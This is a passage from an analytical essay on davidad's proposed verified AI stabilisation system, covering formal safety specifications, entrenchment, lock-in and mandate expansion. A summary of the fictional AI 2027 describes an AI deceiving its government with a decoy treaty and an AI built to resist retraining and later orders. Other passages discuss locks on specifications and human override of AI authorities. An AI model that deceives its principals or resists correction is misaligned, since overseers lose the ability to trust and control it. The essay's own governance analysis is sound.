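davidad put this claim in a precise form and called it the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis ("deontic" means concerned with duties and permissions). It is about measurable features of possible futures in the world model, where a value near zero means that the feared thing isn't happening. According to the hypothesis, there is a set of these features that humans can understand and that has two properties. If all of them stay near zero, people can be reasonably confident that humanity will very probably survive. And a system could very probably keep them at zero with technology that science can reach.

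He doesn't think the present stage of history requires "loading very much of human values" into a system. He regards the result as a stop-gap and expects humanity to need something more ambitious in the long run.

People who will never agree about taxes or religion nearly all want to avoid dying in an engineered pandemic. If a specification covers only dangers like this, far fewer people have to live under someone else's idea of the good life. But the details of davidad's examples are more contentious than the general idea.

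#### Boundaries

davidad hopes to build many of the features out of boundaries. The formal notion is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of something from the outside, so that each affects the other only through the blanket. Skin works roughly like this. A bullet or a virus crosses a person's boundary from outside, so a rule against crossings covers violence and pandemics. A tumour grows inside the boundary, and a system that made sure nobody died of cancer would have to cross it. In Kolly and Segerie's explanation of the plan, davidad accepts this consequence and says that his system probably couldn't be used against cancer.

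A specification made of boundary rules, which covers attacks on people but not diseases such as cancer, makes sense as a stop-gap because cancer won't wipe out humanity and doctors can go on treating it. But it still reflects one side of an old moral dispute. Some people think that protecting others from attack has priority over helping them with illnesses that arise in their own bodies, and that nobody should interfere with a person's body without consent. Others think that a preventable death is equally bad whatever the cause. A risk curve that counted all deaths would reflect the second view. If a licensing system blocked a training run for cancer research, a specification made of boundary rules would not count the lives lost as a result.

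Whoever writes the specification also has to decide what has a boundary. Kolly and Segerie write that the system should respect boundaries "at various levels of the world-model", which could include people, companies and states. Suppose a government is killing a minority inside its own territory. If only people have boundaries, the government is violating them, and a system that intervened would be protecting them. If states have boundaries too, intervening would violate the state's boundary. Diplomats have argued about national sovereignty in such cases for generations. A stabilisation system would have to shut down training runs in countries that never agreed to it, so whoever writes its specification would have to either deny those states a boundary or write an exception.

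#### The previous standard of living

The minimum guaranteed in davidad's plan is everyone's previous standard of living, so the existing distribution is the baseline. Suppose a society has two people, one living on £100,000 a year and the other on £1,000. A policy that changes nothing passes. A policy that raises the total to £120,000 and gives them £90,000 and £30,000 fails, because the richer person loses £10,000. A floor of £10,000 for everyone also sounds modest, but under it the first policy would fail and the second would pass.

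A specification that guarantees people their previous life also needs a date for "previous." If its writers choose the day of deployment, a family whose house burned down a month earlier would be guaranteed only the life it had after the fire.

davidad could reply that a floor is only a minimum. If AI raised the total to £200,000, both people could have £100,000, and that outcome would satisfy either floor. He could add that rich countries and companies would never join a coalition that might make them poorer. That is probably true, but like his coalition criterion it is about what could happen, and it gives the person on £1,000 no reason to think the floor is fair.

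#### Fewer rules leave more to decide elsewhere

The two properties in the hypothesis also conflict, because adding features makes survival more likely if they all stay near zero but makes it harder to keep them all there. Kolly and Segerie expect the stakeholders' requirements to conflict most of the time, so people will have to bargain over them. Their examples include not raising anyone's chance of dying and not physically hurting anyone. A compulsory vaccine during a deadly epidemic violates the second to serve the first.

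If the list stays short, more policies will satisfy it. Closing borders early, inspecting every biology laboratory and vaccinating everyone might each keep the chance of a pandemic near zero, but the first would burden travellers, the second scientists and the third people who refuse vaccines. Under davidad's plan, the bargaining solver would choose among them. A minimal specification therefore leaves many of the value judgements to the bargaining step, where they depend on who counts as a stakeholder.

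Kolly and Segerie say that most of the specification's requirements would be prohibitions, but that some would describe the process the system is meant to carry out, which is the drastic part of the plan. Even the purely protective rules have drawbacks. The 80-decibel limit in davidad's analogy protects people's hearing, but it also bans most rock concerts.

The hypothesis might still be true. Nobody has produced a list of features and shown that it is enough, and Kolly and Segerie treat finding one as a research project. But the hypothesis is about survival, and even a correct list could leave people living under rules that many of them had good reason to reject.

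### Whether formal text exposes the choices

In every example so far, someone wrote the choice down, so Dalrymple and colleagues' argument that outsiders can read and challenge a formal specification applies to all of them. A critic can point to b_rear = 6 and ask why it isn't 4. A supporter of formal specifications can accept that they contain political choices and say that their great advantage is this openness to challenge.

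Drechsler and Plump (2026) defend a version of this position in *Formal Raising*. They wrote a small program that compares possible actions against a table of ethical properties, each with a priority. Protection of life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. The program finds the highest priority at which two actions differ and ranks the one with fewer violations there higher. If an attacker asks where someone is, lying violates truthfulness but telling the truth endangers a life, so the program ranks lying higher.

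In another of their scenarios, someone needs confidential information in an emergency. The program discloses it because serious harm outranks privacy. If a hospital raised privacy from 40 to 95, the same program would withhold the information. Two hospitals that disagreed could compare their tables and find the exact line where they differ. When two actions come out equal, the program doesn't pick one but reports that the table doesn't settle the matter. Drechsler and Plump conclude that formalisation "exposes but cannot settle normative disagreement".

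Drechsler and Plump's priority table doesn't expose every political choice in their program. The program treats endangering life as a yes-or-no property, so an action that endangers one person gets the same mark as one that endangers a thousand. That is a more extreme position on how much large disasters should count than either risk curve, but nobody would find it by reading the priorities. The table also doesn't show how someone decided that a given conversation was "manipulative" before the comparison started. They acknowledge this gap and say that a strict ranking may be too rigid.

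There is also evidence that people can write a rule down exactly without noticing what they have decided. For *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), Escher, Bilik and colleagues asked fifteen teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into software that would tell users how the law applied to them, and recorded over 100 hours of their work. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. Most of the tools gave incorrect advice and made the law look stricter than it is, even when the team included a law student, and the participants didn't recognise the errors.

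The experiment is fairly direct evidence that precision alone does not make authors aware of their choices, although the participants were students writing ordinary code. Experts who spent years on a formal specification would surely do better, and a specification can be much shorter than the software it governs. Real systems have had similar problems. Escher and colleagues mention a Colorado benefits system that asked applicants for food assistance whether they were beggars, a term that appeared nowhere in the law or the official guidance.

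Outside readers may not do much better than authors at noticing these choices. A commenter on davidad's original post objected that people are bad at evaluating formal statements even a few hundred lines long. In reply, davidad said that good formal descriptions might turn out to be surprisingly compact, and that careful review works at scale, since each of Google's several billion lines of code has been reviewed by at least three people. He also hoped AI assistants would help, but warned that reading their output can't replace understanding the formal text. Code review is good at finding mistakes, but a reviewer who checks that the braking formula is correct has little reason to ask whether 6 is the right number. Omissions are even harder to catch, because a reader of a boundary specification would have to think of cancer before noticing that it was missing.

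Leaving a word vague also has advantages. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for groups with different definitions to work together on it. (This is unrelated to davidad's boundaries.) Civil-rights lawyers and people worried about extinction can support the same safety institute as long as nobody forces them to agree on one definition. A formal specification requires one definition, so a coalition that was united behind "safe AI" could split over a number such as 10⁻³/N². For a stabilisation system this is probably worth the risk, because the system needs some number, and if the coalition avoids the argument an engineer will choose one.

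Exposing these choices, like publishing a licence list, is useful mainly to people who can act on what they find. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, point out that a small number of people usually make the important design choices in AI, including the objectives that trade safety against fairness and cost. They want everyone affected to have a say at each stage, starting with whether to build the system, and they want people to decide democratically how much weight each group's preferences get. In davidad's plan, those weights would matter when the bargaining solver chose a policy, and they wouldn't appear in the finished safety specification.

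## Why a deployed specification is hard to change

Even if critics of the licensing system convince most people that a number in its specification is wrong, somebody still has to change it. A rule is entrenched when the law or circumstances make it harder to change than ordinary rules.

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, is a strong example of legal entrenchment. According to *Inviolable*, on the reference site Tatsachen über Deutschland, an amendment takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers of parliament, and no majority can amend Article 1, on human dignity, or Article 20, on principles such as democracy and the rule of law. Strictly, the ban in Article 79(3) protects the principles in those articles rather than their wording, and parliament did add a paragraph to Article 20 in 1968. The Basic Law can also be replaced, because under Article 146 it lapses when a new constitution,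 freely adopted by the German people, takes effect.

A policy can become entrenched without such a clause. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, argue that courts and legal scholars have focused almost entirely on formal rules, although politicians also protect their policies by strengthening allies and weakening opponents. For example, a government that introduces a generous pension gives millions of voters a reason to defend it.

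The deployers of a stabilisation system could write a clause into its specification that bars certain amendments, as Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law does. Even without such a clause, the specification would be hard to change, for reasons involving proofs, locks, rivals and money.

### A changed specification needs a new proof

A certificate covers one policy, one specification and one set of world models. If the deployers tighten the specification, the certificate no longer shows that the system complies. If they loosen it, the old certificate still works, because a system that satisfies the stricter rule also satisfies the looser one:

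Pr(π violates φ_new) ≤ Pr(π violates φ_old) ≤ ε

A system can meet a loosened specification and still behave as it did before. Suppose the deployers raise the size limit for unlicensed training runs from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ operations so that a university without a licence can train a model with 5 × 10²⁷. The old system provably meets the new specification, since it blocks every unlicensed run above 10²⁷ and therefore every one above 10²⁸. But it still blocks the university. To let the run through, engineers have to change the policy, and the new policy needs its own proof.

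Similarly, the deployers can drop a world model from the set M and keep the certificate, but adding one voids it. If inspectors discover that people are training large AI models on ships, and no world model in M allows for this, the modellers have to add one that does. The deployers then lose their certificate just when they learn of a danger they had overlooked.

They may have to rewrite the specification as well, because its terms come from the world model. davidad notes that when the world model changes, people will need to "rebase" their stated preferences, a programming term for reapplying your edits to a newer version. Suppose a new kind of chip trains models with analogue signals, so that it's unclear what counts as an operation. Somebody then has to decide what 10²⁷ means for that chip, and people will argue about the limit again.

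Until the new proof is ready, the deployers can keep running the old system, run an unproven one, or switch the system off. If they believe the world faces a 1% chance of catastrophe every year without it, switching it off for six months would mean accepting about a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, so they will almost always keep the old system running, however unfair its specification is.

Cheap proofs would reduce this obstacle. Hickey (2026), in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, proposes that people review only specifications, while AI agents write the code and proofs and regenerate both on demand. In a test on five software components, an agent that had to specify and verify its code cost at most 2.9 times as much as one that only wrote it, and less than 1.4 times as much on three of the five. The test used one model and three runs per condition, and Hickey doesn't claim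 that the figures hold for larger programs. A proof about the world's computing centres would be far larger. But AI tools are likely to keep making proofs cheaper, and human work will then be the slower step, because experts have to audit the new world model and the coalition has to agree on the new text.

### Only a few people can edit it

A system that could rewrite its own specification could make any behaviour compliant, so engineers would have to lock the specification against it. The lock also keeps out everyone else who has no key. If voters elect a government that promised to change the licence list, but the previous government's appointees hold the keys, the new ministers are locked out just as a hacker would be.

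Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, sets the standard that identifiable human institutions must be able to override or dissolve an AI authority without needing abilities greater than their own. Holding a key isn't enough to meet that standard if only a powerful AI system can work out what a revision would do or find the proof for it, because the officials with the key then depend on an AI system's help, possibly from the one they want to restrain. Rost is writing about a superintelligent authority. A licensing system that counts operations is not one, but it too would rest on a world model that few officials could follow.

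A lock can also become permanent by accident. Suppose a revision requires all five existing keys, and each key has a 2% chance per year of disappearing because its holder loses it or dies without passing it on. After ten years, the chance that at least one key is gone is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Nobody could then revise the specification, even if every government wanted to. Engineers can make spare keys, but each spare increases the risk of theft.

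### Nobody can build a rival

Rulers often revise bad rules because companies move abroad, skilled people emigrate, or a neighbouring country tries something different and it works. A stabilisation system deliberately removes part of this pressure. If its limit on model size is too strict, the most convincing evidence would be a larger model trained without harm, but the system prevents anyone without a licence from training one. It also prevents them from training a large model to run a competing system with a better specification.

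Some of that pressure was harmful. Ammann, in *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, describes two opposite ways the arrival of advanced AI could go wrong. One actor or a close-knit coalition may impose its will on everyone else, or competition may wear away everything that doesn't help the competitors win. The rivalry that pushes a government to repeal a stupid licensing rule can also push it to repeal an expensive safety rule. A stabilisation system built to prevent the second kind of repeal also makes the first less likely.

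How much outsiders can still press for changes depends on what the system controls. If it blocks only training runs, newspapers can still criticise the licence list and voters can still remove the ministers who defend it. This seriously limits entrenchment in the countries that deploy the system, as long as they hold fair elections. People in other countries would have to rely on their governments' bargaining power.

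### Licence holders can block a revision

Suppose ten companies have licences to train large models, and each earns an extra £1 billion a year because nobody else can. Their 100 million customers each pay £150 a year more as a result. The customers lose £15 billion and the companies gain £10 billion, so most people would be better off with more licences. But each company has good reason to spend £100 million a year lobbying against new licences, while hardly any customer will spend an evening on the subject to save £150.

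The opposition also shrinks over time. Laboratories that can't train large models lose their researchers and investors, and after ten years few may be left to apply for a licence. Levinson and Sachs describe this kind of entrenchment, in which allies grow stronger and opponents weaker while the formal rules stay the same.

In some cases the licence holders could block a revision without lobbying. In the earlier example of a coalition with 100 points, the two larger companies together held 50. If both got licences and a revision needed more than half of the points, they could block it together.

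New York's taxis show how such an arrangement can last and how it can end. The city capped the number of taxi licences in 1937 and still had about as many taxis seventy years later, partly because licence owners fought any increase. The owners lost some of their control over the market when Uber and other ride-hailing companies found a way around the cap. A verified system enforcing the cap would have blocked Uber's cars from the start.

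### Could a specification last for a million years?

In their 2022 report *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examine how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, could entrench values. They argue from three premises that AGI would make it feasible to build an institution that pursues a fixed set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They don't claim that this is likely or that it would be good.

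**The institution can preserve its values exactly.** Digital information can outlast paper and memory because computers can keep several copies and correct any that differ. Suppose there are three copies, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks. A majority vote gets a bit wrong only if it flips in at least two copies, which has a chance of about 3 in a trillion. More copies lower that chance further.

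This premise is very secure for a formal specification, which is just a file. Preserving its meaning is harder, as the analogue chips showed. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could also preserve minds that know how to interpret the values, such as digital emulations of human brains. This would help preserve the meaning, but the argument would then depend much more on how those minds behave.

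**AI systems can carry out an institution's values without drifting from them.** Human institutions drift because each generation interprets the founders differently. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems might also drift if, as seems true of people, their values are spread over many habits and intuitions that experience can change. They propose that the institution keep original copies of its AI systems, compare later behaviour with that of the originals, and restart any system that has drifted.

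Restarting from an original only helps if the original had the right values, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that in a very capable system. A verified system would have a proof instead, but the proof holds only while the world model stays correct. If the chance that the world model fails is one in a million per hour, as in the earlier example, the guaranteed chance that it stays correct is only about 42% over a century and 0.02% over a thousand years. Guaranteeing a 90% chance over a million years would require an hourly chance of failure of around 1 in 80 billion. The institution could correct its world model along the way, but every correction gives somebody an opening to change the specification too.

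**Nobody can overthrow the institution.** Dictatorships have ended because the dictator died, the army changed sides or a foreign power invaded. An institution that runs on AI systems avoids the first two, because AI systems don't die of old age and the institution doesn't need the loyalty of soldiers. To address the third, Finnveden and colleagues add the condition that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself.

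If that happened, it's hard to see who would remove it. But a licensing system that can cut off training runs has no army, and any large state could disable it by bombing a few buildings. The premise applies to a stabilisation system only if the deployers hold most of the world's power or give the system much more to do than check a list.

The argument gives good reason to fear a world government run by AI, but much less reason to expect a licence list to last a million years. The list could still do a great deal of harm in fifteen years, which would require only that the file stays intact, the system keeps working, and nobody is both strong enough and willing to switch it off. davidad thinks designers can probably avoid lock-in by limiting how far ahead a system plans, but he suggests that the founding coalition might set the limit at some number of decades. A company that couldn't train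 a large model for two decades would probably go out of business in that time.

### A treaty that outranks later orders

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, an American AI called Safer-4 and a Chinese AI called DeepCent-2 negotiate a treaty in July 2028. They agree to design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose main imperative is to enforce the treaty, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it. Factories then start to make tamper-evident chips that can run only treaty-compliant AI systems, and both countries replace their old chips at the same pace.

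The scenario's other ending has a similar deal, which works without either country trusting the other. *AI 2027* explains that cheating halfway would be a mistake, because a country that defects after replacing 30% of its chips has to fight that 30% as well as everything its opponent has. If each country started with 100 equal units of computing power, the defector would have 70 units against 130. With half of its chips replaced, it would have 50 against 150, and with 90% replaced, 10 against 190.

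Suppose both governments come to regard the treaty as a mistake after the replacement is complete. Under ordinary international law, the parties to a treaty can amend it if they all agree. But these governments have no units and Consensus-1 has 200, so the design that stops each country from cheating also stops the two from amending the treaty together. The negotiators could avoid this by including a procedure for joint amendment, but they would have to do it before the chips were in place.

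A worse problem in the story is that the public treaty, which seems to give both countries almost everything they want, is a decoy. The real one gives Safer-4 most of the resources in space and lets it do mostly as it likes on Earth, including replacing the Chinese government. Safer-4 tells the White House the truth, but DeepCent-2 tells China's leaders only about the decoy, and they install the hardware that enforces terms they have never seen. A formal specification that both countries could read and check for themselves would make this trick much harder, which is a reason to favour certificates.

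One reply is that fixed shares matter less when everything is growing. Ammann imagines that Alice starts with two units of resources and Bob with one, and that both double every year. Alice always has twice as much, but each year Bob reaches the amount she had the year before. This argument works for things people can keep producing, but much of a licence's value comes from other companies not having one. *AI 2027* describes a similar case, in which Manhattan penthouses move further out of ordinary people's reach even though everyone has enough to live on.

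The scenario assumes that Consensus-1 and its chips work, and it shows that the choice of terms matters more when the enforcer is perfectly reliable. It is presented as a forecast, not a recommendation, and it can't show that anyone could build the technology.

### The DAO

The DAO, a real program whose creators presented its code as final, turned out to be much easier to overrule. It was an investment fund that ran on Ethereum, a ledger that thousands of computers keep jointly. Investors paid in Ethereum's currency, ether, and could vote on what to fund. Under the published terms, the code took precedence over any plain-language description of it.

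The fund raised about 12 million ether, then worth about $150 million, in the spring of 2016, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2017 report. In June, an attacker diverted 3.6 million ether. The fund's program sent an investor's money before reducing the investor's balance, so the attacker's program could withdraw the same money repeatedly before the balance changed. The code ran as written, and someone who took the published terms literally could argue that the attacker had broken no rule.

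The fund's rules kept the attacker from moving the ether for 27 days. Ethereum's developers used the time to write an update that would transfer it to an account from which investors could withdraw their money. Holders of only around 5% of all ether took part in an informal vote weighted by holdings, and about 87% of the vote was in favour. Most of the network installed the update, which took effect on 20 July. A minority refused and kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic.

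The promise that the code was final lasted only until most of the people who ran the computers wanted to break it. Constitutions also depend on people with the power to ignore them, and Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, treats it as a puzzle that these people so often comply. Engineers, electricians and soldiers could refuse to keep a hated stabilisation system running, and its deployers would be unwise to assume that a proof would stop them.

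Ethereum's users had an unusually easy rescue, though. They owned the machines, and nothing in The DAO could stop them from installing different software, whereas the chips in *AI 2027* are designed to stop owners from doing that. Everyone could see the theft and had nearly four weeks to respond, while an unfair licence list harms people slowly and in ways that are easy to dispute. Ethereum could also split, so people who opposed the reversal kept the ledger they preferred. A stabilisation system can't allow a split, because leaving half the world without limits on training runs would defeat its purpose.

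### Binding yourself and binding other people

Some entrenchment is deliberate and useful. The political theorist Jon Elster gave the best-known defence of it in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. He knew his judgement would fail and guarded against it in advance. On this view, a people can use a constitution to protect itself from what it might do in a panic.

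In March 1933, with the Communist deputies under arrest or in hiding, the German parliament voted by the two-thirds majority required for a constitutional change to let Hitler's government make laws by itself. Article 79(3) of Germany's current constitution exists so that another such majority can't legally do the same. The deployers of a licensing system could similarly argue that some future government will want to raise the limit for a favourite company, and that other countries will hold back their own companies only if they believe that it can't.

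The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron replied in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). He accepts that a friend who holds your car keys while you drink is helping you, because you both agree that you shouldn't drive drunk. But he also imagines Bridget, who has long been torn between two views of religion. One day she settles on a simple faith, locks up her theology books, and gives the key to a friend with orders never to return it. Months later, her doubts come back and she asks for the key. If the friend refuses, he is taking one side of an argument she is still having with herself, rather than protecting her clear judgement from a moment of madness.

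Waldron thinks that constitutional rights are more like Bridget's library than like the car keys, because citizens disagree about them in good faith when they adopt them and continue to disagree afterwards. The comparison to self-binding is even weaker when one group binds another. A university that opposed the licence list from the start did not choose to be bound by it. Elster partly moved towards this view in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), where he accepted that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others.

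Some cases for entrenchment survive Waldron's reply. A majority that can change any rule can also abolish elections, and the losing side can't continue the argument after that. People on both sides therefore have reason to entrench a rule that protects elections, because it keeps the disagreement open. The comparison with Ulysses also fits a ban on releasing engineered pandemics, which almost nobody disputes. It is a poor fit for the limit of 10²⁷ operations and the names on the list, because people will disagree about both when the deployers write them and will have good reason to reconsider as they learn what larger models do.

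The deployers could therefore lock the ban on pandemics and keep the licence list open to revision, but only by leaving the list out of the locked text. Whoever can edit the list would then control licences.

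## How a mandate to stabilise the world expands

A stabilisation system's power can grow even when its specification is locked. In mandate expansion, a power widens beyond its original purpose. People can cause this by reading a term more broadly, by extending control from a danger to the earlier steps that lead to it, or by letting someone else write the detailed rules.

Rost argues that an authority more capable than any human institution faces structural pressure to expand, since it will look like the best body to handle each new problem. Even unelected bodies run by humans tend to outgrow what their creators intended. Both can happen without anyone being greedy for power.

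### Reading a term more broadly

Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force. It let the president use force against "those nations, organizations, or persons he determines planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the attacks, and against anyone who had harboured those responsible. Congress had rejected a White House draft that would also have authorised force to pre-empt any future terrorism against the United States.

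By the end of 2016, according to a White House report on its legal authority, the United States was using force under this law in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Yemen, Somalia and Libya. One target was al-Shabaab, a Somali group that didn't exist in 2001. The government justified this with the term "associated forces", which isn't in the 2001 text. Jeh Johnson, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2012 that it meant organised armed groups that had joined al-Qaeda's fight against the United States or its partners.

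His successor Stephen Preston defended the strikes on Islamic State in 2015. He said the group had fought Americans since 2004 as al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, and that if its split from al-Qaeda's leaders had put it outside the 2001 law, enemies could control the law's scope by falling out with one another. That is a good argument, and Congress itself had used the term "associated forces" in a law on detention. Still, a series of reasonable readings extended the 2001 law far beyond the people who planned that year's attacks.

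Nobody can broaden a formula by reinterpreting it while the system runs. If the specification tells the system to block unlicensed training runs above 10²⁷ operations, no legal argument can extend the block to runs of 10²⁶.

But that specification names an action, whereas davidad's plan is closer to naming an outcome, such as keeping the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI to at most one in a million a year. The modellers then decide what counts as a "catastrophe" when they define it in the world model. Suppose the first version covers events that kill a million people directly. An economist on the team points out that a banking collapse could kill as many through hunger, and adds this to the model. The edit is sensible, but the system now has to prevent bank runs caused by AI, even though the text of the specification hasn't changed. To do that, it may have to stop trading firms from using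 certain software.

Adding a world model to M can also widen the mandate, because the specification has to hold in every model in M. Suppose companies carry out 1,000 runs of about 10²⁶ operations a year, and no model in M treats these as dangerous. Somebody then adds a model in which each run has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. In that model, the runs together carry a chance of about 1 in 1,000, and the system has to block all but one of them. The person who added the model didn't have to show that it was likely. Kolly and Segerie count it as a strength of the method that modellers needn't assign probabilities to competing theories, and this does help to avoid overlooking dangers.

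In davidad's plan, the log of edits to the world model would make each change easier to find than a reinterpretation of an existing law. But the plan also lets reviewers defer to one another, and a diplomat who would argue for weeks over the word "catastrophe" in a specification will probably defer to economists on the banking model.

### Reaching back to precursors

On 17 March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's forces approached the rebel city of Benghazi, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1973. It authorised member states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians under threat of attack in Libya, and it ruled out a foreign occupation force. Ten members voted for it and five abstained, including Russia, China and Germany.

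The first strikes stopped the advance on Benghazi. The bombing then went on for seven months and extended to command centres in the capital. NATO ended its operation on 31 October, eleven days after rebels killed Gaddafi. In a joint article that April, Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that NATO had to continue while he was in power so that civilians remained protected.

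They trace the danger back through its causes. Soldiers threaten civilians, commanders send the soldiers, and a ruler appoints the commanders, so protecting civilians comes to require a change of government. A committee of the British House of Commons concluded in 2016 that the intervention in Libya had drifted into regime change. Russia cited Libya when vetoing a resolution on Syria in October 2011, so the wider reading of the mandate also made the next one harder to get.

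Proposals to control AI also openly extend from the outcome to be prevented to the steps that could lead to it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of more capable AI. The draft covers "precursor steps" as well as the building of a superintelligence, and lets a technical body modify the list of these steps. Any unauthorised AI development above the treaty's limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence, whatever the developer intends.

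*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, counts an AI system as catastrophically dangerous if it can cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to develop a system that can, or be modified to do either. Each extension makes sense. For example, a model that automates AI research may be harmless in itself and still produce a dangerous successor within months. But a lot of ordinary research software also contributes to such systems in some way, and someone has to decide how much of it the definition covers.

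### How far a compute limit has to fall

The licensing system can reach more and more people without anyone redefining anything. Suppose its deployers chose 10²⁷ operations because training a dangerous model takes about that much. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g every year, the limit has to fall at the same rate to catch the same models:

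limit after n years = 10²⁷ / gⁿ

If g is 3, the limit has to fall 27-fold in three years, to about 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations, and if g is 6, it has to fall 216-fold, to about 4.6 × 10²⁴. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone has been able to download since 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, by the estimate Scher and colleagues use. So if g is 6, a system built to stop some of the largest training runs in the world would, three years later, block a company from training a model with that much computation.

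Nobody knows g precisely. One widely used estimate comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models, in which the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8.4 months. That makes g about 2.7, with a range of roughly 2 to 6, the same range as in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Scher and colleagues round it to 3.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, takes a weighted average of that study and three others and gets about 2.5, with a range of about 1.5 to 7.5. But half of the weight goes to the cost of running models, while the limit applies to training them.

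Other recent estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance of it being between 2 and 50. His estimate includes the further training that developers do after the main run, which earlier estimates mostly missed. He calls the evidence shoddy and jokes about how arbitrary his guess is. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its figure by averaging over capability levels with subjective weights.

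The table applies these figures to the licensing system. The last column gives the number of chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, that would reach the limit in 116 days. Reaching the original limit in that time would need 100,000 chips.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Estimate | Limit after three years | Chips to reach it in 116 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Tadepalli | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 6,400 |
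| 3 times | Scher and colleagues | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 3,700 |
| 6 times | top of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 460 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 10²⁴ | 100 |
| 60 times | MIRI | 4.6 × 10²¹ | fewer than 1 |

The last row is hard to believe as a three-year forecast, and all the rows may exaggerate somewhat. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that most of the measured gains come from changes that help large runs much more than small ones. At 10¹⁵ operations, all the innovations it tested gave a combined gain of only about 8 times, compared with an estimated 22,000 times for a decade of progress at the frontier. If that pattern holds, the limit won't have to fall as fast once it is low. However, the experiments used tiny models, so the paper's conclusions about large ones are extrapolations.

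Licensed models could push the limit down again. Ho thinks that better training data explains much of the progress, and one source of good data is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. If an unlicensed company could distil a licensed model trained with 10²⁷ operations at the same ratio, it would need only 3 × 10²⁵, and the system would ignore it. (The ratio may well be worse for today's models.)

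A lower limit also covers many more developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 there will be 81 models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and 165 with more than 10²⁵. Lowering the limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would therefore roughly double the number of models that the deployers had to rule on. In the same forecast, even a fixed limit covers more models every year, because developers keep spending more on training.

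If g stays at 3, the limit falls within about ten and a half years to what a single chip can do in 116 days. If g is 10, this takes five years. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous on this trend, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. The last reduction in the limit would be made for the same reason as the first.

### Freezing the limit or lowering it

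If the deployers refused to lower the limit, it would protect people less every year. After three years with g at 3, a run just below 10²⁷ operations, which anyone could do without a licence, would produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations when the deployers set the limit.

How much this matters depends on whether a model is dangerous because it has reached a fixed level of capability or because it is ahead of the defenders. If a model above some level lets a small group make a pandemic virus, it will be about as dangerous in ten years as it is now, unless vaccines or other defences improve a great deal. But a model that finds flaws in software may be nearly harmless once defenders have used better models to repair those flaws, and a frozen limit might then be too strict. Scher and colleagues expect that at least one new technology will be too hard to defend against, and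 suggest biological weapons as a possible example. They allow that defenders may eventually gain the advantage against cyber attacks, after a dangerous interval.

The deployers could also try to stop g from rising, or even hold it at 1, by restricting research into better algorithms. Under the MIRI treaty, inspectors would allow larger training runs to use only techniques on an approved list, and governments would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but necessary here. Barnett thinks any restraint that lasts more than a few months will probably need some such restrictions.

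This keeps the number in the specification fixed, but the mandate now covers people's work as well as their chips. It would also have to cover AI systems that do research. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, software progress kept accelerating with no additional researchers or chips. He warns that the 49% isn't a probability, and his model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for training and experiments would slow progress. If he is even roughly right, the deployers would have to watch what people do with existing models. Barnett points out that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

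The United Nations had to choose between keeping a failing mandate in the Democratic Republic of Congo and widening it. In 1999 the Security Council sent up to 90 military liaison officers there. Over the next decade the mission grew into a force of many thousands with authority to protect civilians, and in 2010 the Council added "stabilization" to its name. In November 2012 a rebel group called M23 captured the city of Goma while peacekeepers were stationed there.

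The Council responded in March 2013 with Resolution 2098, which created an Intervention Brigade to carry out offensive operations and "neutralize" armed groups. This was a large step for peacekeepers, who normally use force only to defend themselves or their mandate. Supporters argued that the mission couldn't protect civilians by waiting for the next attack, and the Congolese government wanted the brigade. To reassure doubters, the Council authorised it for an initial year, "on an exceptional basis and without creating a precedent".

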